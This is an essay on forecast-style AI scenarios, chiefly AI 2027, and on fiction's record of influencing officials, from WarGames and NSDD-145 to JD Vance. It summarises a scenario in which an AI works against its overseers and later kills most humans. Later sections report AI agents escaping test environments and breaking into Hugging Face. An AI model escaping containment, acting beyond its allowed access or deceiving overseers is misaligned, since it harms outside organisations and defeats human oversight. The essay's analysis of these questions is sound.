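# AI forecast scenarios and fiction as means of influencing policy

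## What separates a forecast-style scenario from a novel or film?

Some writers try to influence how governments prepare for future wars, accidents and technologies by telling stories about them. A forecast-style scenario narrates the future with dates and cited sources, and its authors say it is their best guess, or at least a serious possibility. Conventional fiction means novels and films made primarily as stories, with no claim that their events will happen. Useful fiction, or FICINT (short for "fictional intelligence"), lies somewhere between because its authors base a story on documented research and write it for military or policy readers.

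Many of the older examples concern war. In 1978 the retired British general John Hackett published *The Third World War: August 1985*, and in the 1983 film *WarGames* a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war through a military computer. In the 2020s writers also took up artificial intelligence, and the main example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues.

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and his co-authors published the scenario online on 3 April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up research into their own successors. Chinese spies steal one of the systems, the race between the two countries gets closer, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, defined as an AI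 system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

### What a reader meets

The site's headings each cover part of a year up to late 2026 (the first is "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents"), then a month at a time through 2027, then a year at a time to 2030. A side panel shows forecasts that change as the reader scrolls. The site's figures for 2026 include $1 trillion in worldwide AI capital spending, 38 gigawatts of peak AI power draw and $35 billion in annual revenue for OpenBrain.

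*AI 2027* puts its technical details in expandable boxes. In the box on the theft of OpenBrain's model, about 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of a 2.5-terabyte file at under a gigabyte a second, and the thieves finish in less than two hours. Another box lists milestones by month. A "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December.

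The separate *Footnotes* page has about 180 notes. Some make a vague line in the story more precise. Where the main text describes clumsy AI agents in mid-2025, *Footnotes* predicts that such agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, compared with 38% for OpenAI's existing agent, Operator. Some notes show arithmetic, such as 20,000 workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year costing $4 billion. Many are guesses, admissions of doubt or jokes, so the number of notes doesn't show how many sources there are. For example, after the AIs have killed almost everyone and scanned the victims' brains for possible revival, *Footnotes* adds that arguably only a few people died. The scenario also has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals that AI systems might acquire, and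 security.

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that its latest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system. The reader then chooses between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 a descendant of Agent-4 kills nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up part of its lead to rebuild its AI with a design whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

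### How the authors made it

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the five authors, says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Romeo Dean worked part-time, mainly on chips and security. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo first says the work took five people more than half a year full-time, and later says it took five people a whole year.

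The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario in chronological order, first the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until it reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started over. When the story reached 2027, where trend lines were no longer much help, the writers would pause to run war games. According to the project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

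Kokotajlo's favourite product of these games is a working lie detector. In one session, the players had their superhuman AIs build one. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. But the president in the game also used the device on his own people, found out how many were only pretending to be loyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered copying a war game into the scenario but decided against it. They do mention the polygraph in a footnote to the slowdown ending, where they consider whether Washington could use one to convince Beijing that China's own AI is untrustworthy. They think it could not, because China would not trust an American machine and China's AI might rig a Chinese one.

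Outside readers gave feedback in several rounds. In the largest, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people left comments. Kokotajlo told Sun that the experts consulted included think-tank staff in Washington and some congressional staffers. The front page lists about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people, while the "About" page lists more than a dozen exercises in one paragraph, over 30 in another, and hundreds of reviewers. These counts may cover different dates or different things. This whole account of how the scenario was made relies on the authors' own report.

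Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. His co-authors say he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

Only some of the supporting research came before the story, according to Lifland's account to AXRP. The team did much of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the scenario. For the AIs' goals, they listed hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story. The timelines and takeoff supplements came later. They helped space out the milestones, but mainly explained reasoning the team already had. These two supplements cover the scenario's most contested claims, so the written justification for those claims mostly came after the plot.

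### Mode, median and the year in the title

Kokotajlo argues that dates make a scenario falsifiable, meaning precise enough for later events to show it to be wrong. Anyone can check the OSWorld forecast by looking up what agents scored in mid-2025, but no event would settle the line in *AI 2027* about Chinese leaders "starting to feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI at human level) in mid-2026. The format does not need a year of work. Kokotajlo told Sun that two people who each write a single page with dates can find the point where their stories diverge, and so know when they will learn who was right. Other people have since graded the early entries of *AI 2027* against what happened.

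What exactly the title commits its authors to is less obvious. They were predicting a modal year, and many readers took it for a median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines both. The modal year is the single year in which the forecaster thinks an event most likely to happen. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of having happened. When a forecast is lopsided the two come apart, and forecasts of a new technology usually are lopsided, because it cannot arrive before today and may take decades. Here is an invented example for the arrival of AGI:

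| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later (no single year above 5%) or never | 37% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year gets as much as 20%. The median is 2029, the first year in which the running total passes 50%. A forecaster with these numbers could honestly set a story in 2027 and still see a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

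When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and they wrote in the first footnote that the scenario showed something like their mode. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began writing. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before release, but the team did not change the story's dates. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. In November 2025, after their estimates had moved even later, they added a notice about the mode to the front page.

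### Sources and dates do not always go together

Notes and dates are separate marks of seriousness. AI 2027 has both, but some older works have only one. P. W. Singer and August Cole's *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China, found many military readers. It has endnotes like a work of research but never gives the year of its war. Hackett put the month and year of his war in the title and told it as a history written afterwards, but included no notes that would let readers check it.

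| | Events tied to a calendar | No fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources on show** | *AI 2027*: footnotes and supplements; entries by month through 2027 | *Ghost Fleet*: endnotes; a war in an unspecified near future |
| **No sources on show** | *The Third World War: August 1985*: no notes; the date is in the title | *WarGames*: no notes; the action takes place in the audience's own present |

The rows are based on what the audience can see. A screenwriter may consult as many experts as a forecaster does, but a cinema audience cannot look up what those experts said. Sources also differ in what they support. An endnote in *Ghost Fleet* can show that a weapon exists or that engineers are working on it, but not that the novel's war will happen, and Singer and Cole do not say that it will.

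Including a date doesn't necessarily make a story a forecast either. When no world war had broken out by September 1985, nobody could fairly say Hackett had been refuted, because he was warning about weak Western defences rather than predicting a war that August. Kokotajlo noticed the same thing at a workshop where the organisers asked people to write short stories about the future of AI. Some, including him, wrote a timeline of dated events. Others described a day in a character's life in, say, 2035, which gave a date but predicted nothing in particular.

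The definition of a forecast-style scenario therefore needs its third element, the authors' claim to be guessing what will happen, because a work can have notes and dates without making that claim. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work from Kokotajlo's group, has a year in its title, but Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe it as a proposal, not a prediction.

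### Is it a separate genre?

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point in an argument, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to work out what would actually happen. He says that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't even trying to represent reality correctly.

The linguist Emily Bender, who runs a podcast and newsletter about AI hype with the sociologist Alex Hanna, thinks AI 2027 is fan fiction. *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (Bender, 2025) defines fan fiction as a story set in someone else's world, for readers who already know that world. AI 2027, she argues, borrows its world from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from a group of movements, including the Rationalists, that she calls TESCREAL, and it is coherent only to people who already accept that world's logic. She objects to its authors presenting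 a derivative work as original and as non-fiction in order to influence policymakers, not to fan fiction itself. She has also dropped her earlier phrase "bad fan fiction" because, as an outsider to the fandom, she cannot judge the quality.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies' claims, has also called AI 2027 a work of fiction, although the AI Futures Project thanks him by name among its reviewers. A New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), describes the scenario as "rigorously researched science fiction". The columnist means this kindly, since he thinks the exercise is worth doing. In the same column, Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objects that the forecast lacks grounding in scientific evidence. This is a different complaint from calling it fiction, because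 Farhadi treats AI 2027 as a forecast and finds it a poor one.

The authors' method supports Kokotajlo best on the race branch, which they report writing forwards with no ending in mind. They also made some revisions that a novelist wouldn't need to make. An early draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, become law, and they changed the text when the real bill failed. They also included details they barely believed. Their story has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo says they picked a name after asking people in Washington and learning that nobody knew who would win.

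The slowdown branch fits his definition much less well, because the authors had a destination in mind. They admit in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they also tried to write a version in which success depended less on luck, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. One can defend the branch, as he does, as a conditional forecast of the most likely route if things go well. But some of his reasons for including it concern the audience. With one ending, readers might have thought the authors more certain than they were, and with two the scenario would appeal to a wider range of people.

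Even on the race branch, the "best guess" involves some artistic judgement. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story made up of the most likely months is, as a whole, too uneventful to be likely. The authors tried to correct for this by including some improbable events, though Lifland suspects they included too few. They had no model for deciding how many to include, so they had to judge how strange the future should feel, as novelists do.

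Bender's word "disguised" is hard to reconcile with the text of AI 2027, which calls OpenBrain fictional and presents the scenario as one of many possible futures. While still recruiting reviewers, the AI Futures Project stated that any forecast so specific would inevitably be inaccurate. Unlike fan fiction, AI 2027 also commits to a benchmark score by the middle of the year. Bender is right that the project wants to affect policy, since it says on the scenario's front page that it hopes to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. But a forecast can be meant to influence people and still be a forecast, as when a weather forecaster wants people to take umbrellas.

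Bender's point about borrowed premises is stronger, and it would stand without the fan fiction label. AI 2027 depends on AI research speeding up enormously once AI does the research. Its takeoff supplement argues for this premise, but many of the reviewers it thanks by name work in AI safety or write about it sympathetically, which leaves them better placed to catch mistakes within the premise than to doubt it. The list also includes Marcus, which helps a little. Kokotajlo uses the fan fiction label himself. He told Sun that he would love people to take AI 2027, pick the point where they disagree, and write their own "little fanfiction" from there.

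AI 2027 becomes more speculative as it goes on, though both sides argue as if it were the same kind of document throughout. A box at the end of 2026 explains that the story up to that point relies heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and that what follows is much less predictable. The scenario has AI overtake humans at everything within a year, but says this could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. By October 2027, it compares the task of forecasting to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Its war games start in April 2027 because, by its own account, nothing after that month feels close to a robust prediction. Both endings come after that month, so a reader who wants only the forecast could stop before reaching either.

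## What have officials done after reading or watching each form?

Writers who hope to influence a government tend to celebrate when someone powerful reads their work. But an official can read something and do nothing about it. If someone claims that a film "influenced" a president, that could mean he enjoyed it on a Saturday night or that he signed an order because of it. Five levels of influence keep these claims apart:

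1. An official read or saw the work.
2. An official cited it, by recommending it or using it to support a point.
3. An official asked staff about it.
4. An official commissioned work because of it, such as a study or a review.
5. An official changed a policy because of it.

Minutes or a recording can settle the first three levels, which only concern what somebody did. Levels 4 and 5 are much harder to establish because they also involve cause and effect. An official's own words are about as good as a document for showing that he read a book, but they are poor evidence of what the book changed, since people don't reliably know what changed their minds. An author's report that someone in government liked the book is weaker evidence of both.

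### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The best example of fiction influencing officials is *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who gets into a military computer. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructs officials' response to the film from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

*WarGames* opened across the United States on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, 8 June according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss upcoming nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. At one point Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail,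 and some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Many people had also thought he was being far-fetched three months earlier, when he called for laser weapons that could shoot down missiles in space.

Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it and gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later, Vessey told the president that the problem was much worse than he thought.

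Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies across several agencies, according to Kaplan. These ended 15 months later, on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Latham was its main author.

The directive survives as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), so policy certainly changed. But Latham and his colleagues justified it by citing advances in microelectronics, which had blurred the line between telecommunications and computing, and didn't mention a film. The link between Reagan's evening at Camp David and the directive therefore depends on Kaplan's account and the people he interviewed.

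His account also shows that Vessey needed only a week because the government already knew so much about the risk. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, wrote a paper about the dangers of connecting computers to one another. He argued that a computer in a locked room was fairly safe, but that once many people could reach it from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in and take secret files. Ware served on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. Latham also knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he assumed that other countries could learn to do the same to the United States.

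Some of the official policy also predated the film. After NSDD-145, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee adopted procedures that replaced a communications security directive from June 1979, so Washington had a policy on part of the problem four years before *WarGames*. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is a 12-page draft directive on the same subject, which the agency's archive dates to 1 September 1983. If the date is right, officials had a draft less than three months after Reagan asked his question. Because the draft is later than the film, it can't show whether they worked quickly or already had text ready.

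Members of Congress were working on computer security too. A House subcommittee wrote its own report with recommendations, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's audit office, found the directive broadly in line with them. But Congress also knew the film. In a 1984 report on computer crime legislation, the House Judiciary Committee cited *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. The subcommittee's recommendations therefore don't establish that the policy would have arrived without the film.

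The film was realistic on this point because its writers had asked Ware. Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began the screenplay around 1980, after a hacker friend told them about "demon-dialing", in which a program phones every number in an area code and records which ones a modem answers. They wanted their hero to find the military computer this way, but wondered whether such a machine would be connected to public telephone lines. Lasker called RAND's public affairs office, which put him in touch with Ware. Ware, who had helped design the real computer's software, told the writers that it was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

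Ware's warning reached Reagan through a film, and Reagan's question about the film reached Latham. Latham had known about the warning for years, so the film was important because it got the president to ask. According to Kaplan, nobody had brought Ware's concerns to the top of the government in the 16 years since his paper.

*WarGames* had much less effect on what the directive contained. In the film, the danger comes from a curious boy and a computer that cannot tell a game from a war. Latham's text is mostly about hostile powers intercepting American communications. It put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout government and business, even though the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. That arrangement seems to reflect Latham's background as a former NSA analyst more than the film's plot.

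Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving the agency so much power at home, and he got a law through Congress that overrode the directive. In July 1990 the president signed a revised version, which replaced the original policy after less than six years. The National Security Council (1992) released part of the revised version after a freedom of information request.

Accounts from people who were in the room show that *WarGames* reached the first three levels. The evidence for level 4 is nearly as strong, because Vessey's inquiry was a direct response to the president's question. The film probably reached level 5 too, since the studies led to the directive, but Latham and others had their own reasons for wanting one.

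### A novel for Thatcher and a film for Biden

Reagan took other stories about war seriously, including the 1983 television film *The Day After*. In October 1986, shortly after meeting the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, he told Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher on the telephone that she should read *Red Storm Rising*, Tom Clancy's novel about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union that both sides fight without nuclear weapons. According to the British note of the call, which the National Archives in London released in 2015, he thought the book gave an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy.

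The British official's record is good evidence because it was written at the time by someone with no reason to promote the novel. It puts Reagan at level 2. It doesn't show that Thatcher read the book, or that Reagan asked anyone to study the war it describes. By 1986 Reagan had held strong views about the Soviet Union for decades, and Clancy's plot suited them. The novel may have made those views more vivid, which is useful to a politician who liked to argue through stories, but no known decision depended on it.

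Joe Biden's case is closer to the subject of AI, and people often tell it as a second *WarGames*. In 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, and early in the film it causes a submarine to sink with its crew. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

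Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, before signing his executive order on AI in October 2023. When the order came out, Reed told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about if he wasn't concerned already. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how well software could clone a voice. Biden was already concerned before he saw the film, and the White House had been meeting the heads of AI companies since May. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was developing an executive order.

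If Biden had not watched the film, the order would almost certainly have come out anyway, probably with the same contents. His viewing reaches level 1 on the evidence, which comes from an aide rather than from Biden himself. By contrast, if Reagan had watched something else on 4 June 1983, he would not have asked about the problem that Wednesday. Latham and Ware would still have known about it, and somebody might have raised it later.

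### What Vance said about "the paper"

Vice President JD Vance is the most famous government official to have read a forecast-style scenario. New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in May 2025 for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the part about AI at length in *AI #117*.

Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast, but Douthat interrupted to say that if he had read the paper, Vance had the gist. Vance didn't finish his sentence, so he didn't say what he had taken from the paper.

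Vance did not give the paper's title either. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had published a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo on 15 May under a headline about the forecast for 2027, so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. This is a fair inference, but Axios' *First look*, an article about the launch of *AI 2040*, and Rodriguez and Cox state as fact that he read *AI 2027*.

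Vance came close to citing *AI 2027* in support of his security concerns, mentioning it straight after he listed them. He thought people might soon wake up to find that cybersecurity no longer existed, that bank accounts were no longer safe, or that AI had disrupted communications in space. Elsewhere in the interview, though, he didn't sound persuaded by the paper. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change", whereas in *AI 2027* AI systems overtake humans at everything within about a year. He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before, and he thought truck drivers would work safer hours for higher pay.

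Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he wasn't asking about "the ultimate Skynet scenario", and he mentioned the arms race before Vance did. Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question." His reason was that China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who follow AI policy disagree about how good this answer was. thezvi took Vance to be open to a pause if one was needed and China paused too, and called that a reasonable opening bid and much better than he had expected. He also pointed out that in *AI 2027* the United States gets into a strong enough position to slow down, which addresses Vance's worry. People who defend this reading also find it remarkable that a vice president didn't dismiss the idea at once, after American policymakers had talked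 about competing with China for more than a decade.

Some critics of *AI 2027* take Vance's remarks as proof that it failed. They argue that a scenario meant to make the White House take a pause seriously should not have spent so many pages on a thrilling race with a Chinese rival, because a politician who has to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China. On this reading, Vance remembered the plot but missed the warning. His reason for doubting a pause was much like the fictional committee's main reason for keeping its dangerous AI running in the race ending, which is that China is close behind.

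In an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said that a version of this criticism may be right. He said that Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Kokotajlo's group is inadvertently strengthening a harmful story about a race with China. Ngo would rather reject the premise of a race, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo said his group writes about the race because people in Washington already think in those terms.

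We can't tell from the interview which reading is correct. To know whether *AI 2027* moved Vance towards a pause or away from one, we would need his answer to the same question before he read it. Douthat also mentioned the arms race in his question, so Vance could have given the same answer without having read anything. The favourable reading fits his words slightly better, since "I don't know" is not a refusal, but his answer is better evidence of his attitude than of the scenario's effect on it.

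Vance's later remarks are little help in judging whether *AI 2027* influenced him. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he told a Christian podcaster he was uneasy about the personification of AI and some of its uses. His greatest worry in Rome was similar. He talked at length there about lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and said he had discussed the subject with the Pope that day. These concerns are not the main subject of *AI 2027*.

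Level 1 is still arguably a good result. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance whom thezvi quotes, called Vance's remark a win for people who write essays. He argued that senior politicians and their staff are going to read something, and that the alternative to a careful writer may be a commentator on cable television. He is right that reading has some value even when nobody can trace a decision to it. Vance read about 50 pages on a subject that many of his colleagues know only from briefings, and he brought it up himself.

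### The readers of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would eventually take charge of building superintelligence. The series has fewer invented scenes than *AI 2027*, but it includes dates and trend lines, and Aschenbrenner claims to be describing what will happen.

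Ivanka Trump, the reader thezvi names, recommended the essays on social media in September 2024. She held no government post then, although she had advised her father during his first term. She may have passed the essays on to people with more power, but there is no record of it. Her recommendation would have earned a 2 if she had been in office, but because she wasn't, it doesn't belong on the scale.

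Five months after Aschenbrenner published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation closely resembles his prediction. The commissioners might have got the idea from him, from someone who had read him, or from the long-standing habit in Washington of proposing a Manhattan Project for urgent problems. Without a statement from a commissioner or a draft that credits the essays, the resemblance is not enough to assign a level.

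Even less is recorded about how officials responded to *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years, with inspectors from both countries verifying the deal. Axios saw the paper before its publication in July 2026, and its article names no official who had read it. Kokotajlo didn't name one either in the interview he recorded with Lawfare on 3 August. He didn't seem to expect quick success, telling Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". By contrast, *Europe 2031*, which he regards as clearly inspired by *AI 2027*, was aimed at readers in Brussels.

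The same Axios article describes the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. The administration had changed its tone before *AI 2040* came out, but later readers of the article could easily get the order wrong and credit the proposal with the change.

### When one event follows another

Kokotajlo himself gave an example of the causal problem. He told Lawfare that after his group published *AI 2040*, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic then more or less endorsed the petition, which he found very encouraging because the companies had until recently basically been planning to go as fast as possible.

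He didn't say that *AI 2040* caused the petition, but a listener could infer it because the petition came later and asked for something similar. People who work at AI companies have plenty of other reasons to worry, though. In July, for example, they also learned that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. We would need to know who drafted the petition, when they started, and whether they had read the proposal by then before crediting *AI 2040*.

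The host, Kevin Frazier, also brought up a change in the forecasts of Kokotajlo's group after publication. The group had estimated a 15% chance that governments would adopt Plan A and a 30% chance that they would keep racing by default. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it changed these estimates to 18% and 20%, respectively. Frazier attributed the changes to the break-in, not to the publication of a persuasive document.

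It is also hard to tell whether a work influenced an official who cites it, because people tend to quote what they agree with. Reagan already distrusted the Soviet Union when he praised Clancy, and Biden was already worried about AI when he saw the Entity. Their reactions could equally mean that the story changed their minds or that they liked it because it matched their views. Aides also have their own reasons to mention a film, since a president watching a Tom Cruise movie makes a better anecdote than months of meetings.

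*WarGames* is stronger evidence of influence because Reagan did more than approve of the film. He asked a question he apparently couldn't answer, and he asked someone who could order an investigation. A new question is harder to explain as confirmation of an old belief. It also leads to dated memos, which historians can use to check whether the work began before or after he saw the film.

| Work and official | Level reached | What the claim rests on | Main reason for doubt |
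|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, Reagan | 4, and probably 5 | The text of NSDD-145; Kaplan's interviews and archival research | Ware and Latham already knew of the danger; the directive gives other reasons |
| *Red Storm Rising*, Reagan | 2 | A British note of the telephone call | The novel agreed with views he already held |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, Biden | 1 | His deputy chief of staff's words | Work on the order was already under way |
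| *AI 2027*, Vance | 1, arguably 2 | His own words to Douthat | He gave no title and didn't say what he had learned |
| *Situational Awareness* | None shown | Ivanka Trump's public recommendation | She held no office at the time |
| *AI 2040* | None shown | Its authors' interviews | Later events resemble its advice, but nobody has shown a link |

Fiction comes out ahead in the table only because of one film, *WarGames*. Kaplan begins by conceding that movies rarely influence public policy, and *WarGames* is famous partly because it is an exception. Nobody keeps a list of the thrillers that presidents watched and did not act on.

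The older cases are also better documented because their archives are open. NSDD-145 was classified when Reagan signed it, and the note of his call to Thatcher took 29 years to come out. If Vance asked his staff for a memo on *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025, the public would have no way of knowing by the end of 2026. The scenarios' low levels therefore reflect only what has come out so far, and one released memo could move *AI 2027* from level 1 to level 3.

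## Do footnotes and models make a scenario credible to analysts?

American intelligence analysts work under written rules about evidence, so those rules are a fair test of a scenario meant to persuade them. In 2004, after the 11 September attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the intelligence agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis. The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

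### What analysts have to show

Under the directive, analysts should cite each source and describe its quality: how old its information is, whether it was in a position to know, and what motives or biases it might have. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, encourages them to add a statement assessing their sources as a whole.

The rules on uncertainty include a fixed vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means a 20–45% chance, "likely" means 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Analysts must also explain where their uncertainty comes from and say which future events would change their minds.

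Analysts have to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives, especially when forecasting complicated trends or when an improbable event would have very large effects. They must not shape their analysis to promote a policy.

These rules don't apply to a novelist or a nonprofit in Berkeley, but an analyst who wants to use their work has to find a way to satisfy the rules.

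| Directive 203 | *AI 2027* | A typical novel |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources and their quality | About 180 notes, a mix of links, arithmetic and guesses | No sources on show (*Ghost Fleet* is an exception) |
| Give the likelihood of events | Probability distributions in a supplement, but the story tells events as facts | None |
| State the assumptions | Some are in boxes and supplements | Buried in the plot |
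| Assess alternatives | Two endings, which share the same fast takeoff | Usually one plot |
| Don't advocate a policy | The authors hope to steer events, but say they are giving their best guess | The author can argue for anything |

*AI 2027* does far better than a novel, but it would still fail as an intelligence product. Its biggest problem is how it handles uncertainty. In the story, superhuman coders simply arrive in March 2027, but Eli Lifland's mid-2025 update to the timelines model gave a roughly 25–40% chance that they would exist by the end of that year. An intelligence analyst would have to call that "unlikely".

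The directive also says that analysts should not dodge difficult judgements just to avoid being wrong, and that they should be clear enough about timing for someone to check their accuracy later. *AI 2027* does very well on this standard, and few other documents about AI follow it as closely.

### Why detail misleads

Details make a story easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake ease of imagining for likelihood. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes.

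One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the answers, which limits the effect of a few very large ones, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

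The second group gave an invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that the first group gave the break alone. That can't be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a break. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives the break a cause, so the second group could picture a story instead of a bare event.

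However, no forecaster in this experiment saw both versions, so nobody knowingly rated the chain of events as more likely than one part of it. The results show that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was further off. Perhaps the first group guessed too low because none of them had thought of Poland. If so, the extra detail helped the second group by reminding them of a way the event could happen, even though it also distorted their sense of the odds.

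The more steps a scenario has, the less likely it is that all of them will happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the directive's vocabulary, each step is likely but the whole scenario is very unlikely. At 90% per step the chance is 35%, and even at 95% it is only 60%.

A good footnote can raise a reader's confidence in one step of a scenario from 80% to 90%, but it doesn't lead the reader to multiply the probabilities of all the steps. A scenario with a source at every step may therefore seem much more likely than it is.

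An 11% chance for one route is not by itself a good reason to dismiss *AI 2027*, because many other routes may lead to the same outcome. The fictional committee could vote 7–3 instead of 6–4, or Chinese spies could fail to steal the model, and superintelligence might still arrive in the same year. The steps that matter are the ones the conclusion requires. One of these is the early arrival of the superhuman coder, which *AI 2027* defends with a forecasting model.

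### The curve that reaches infinity

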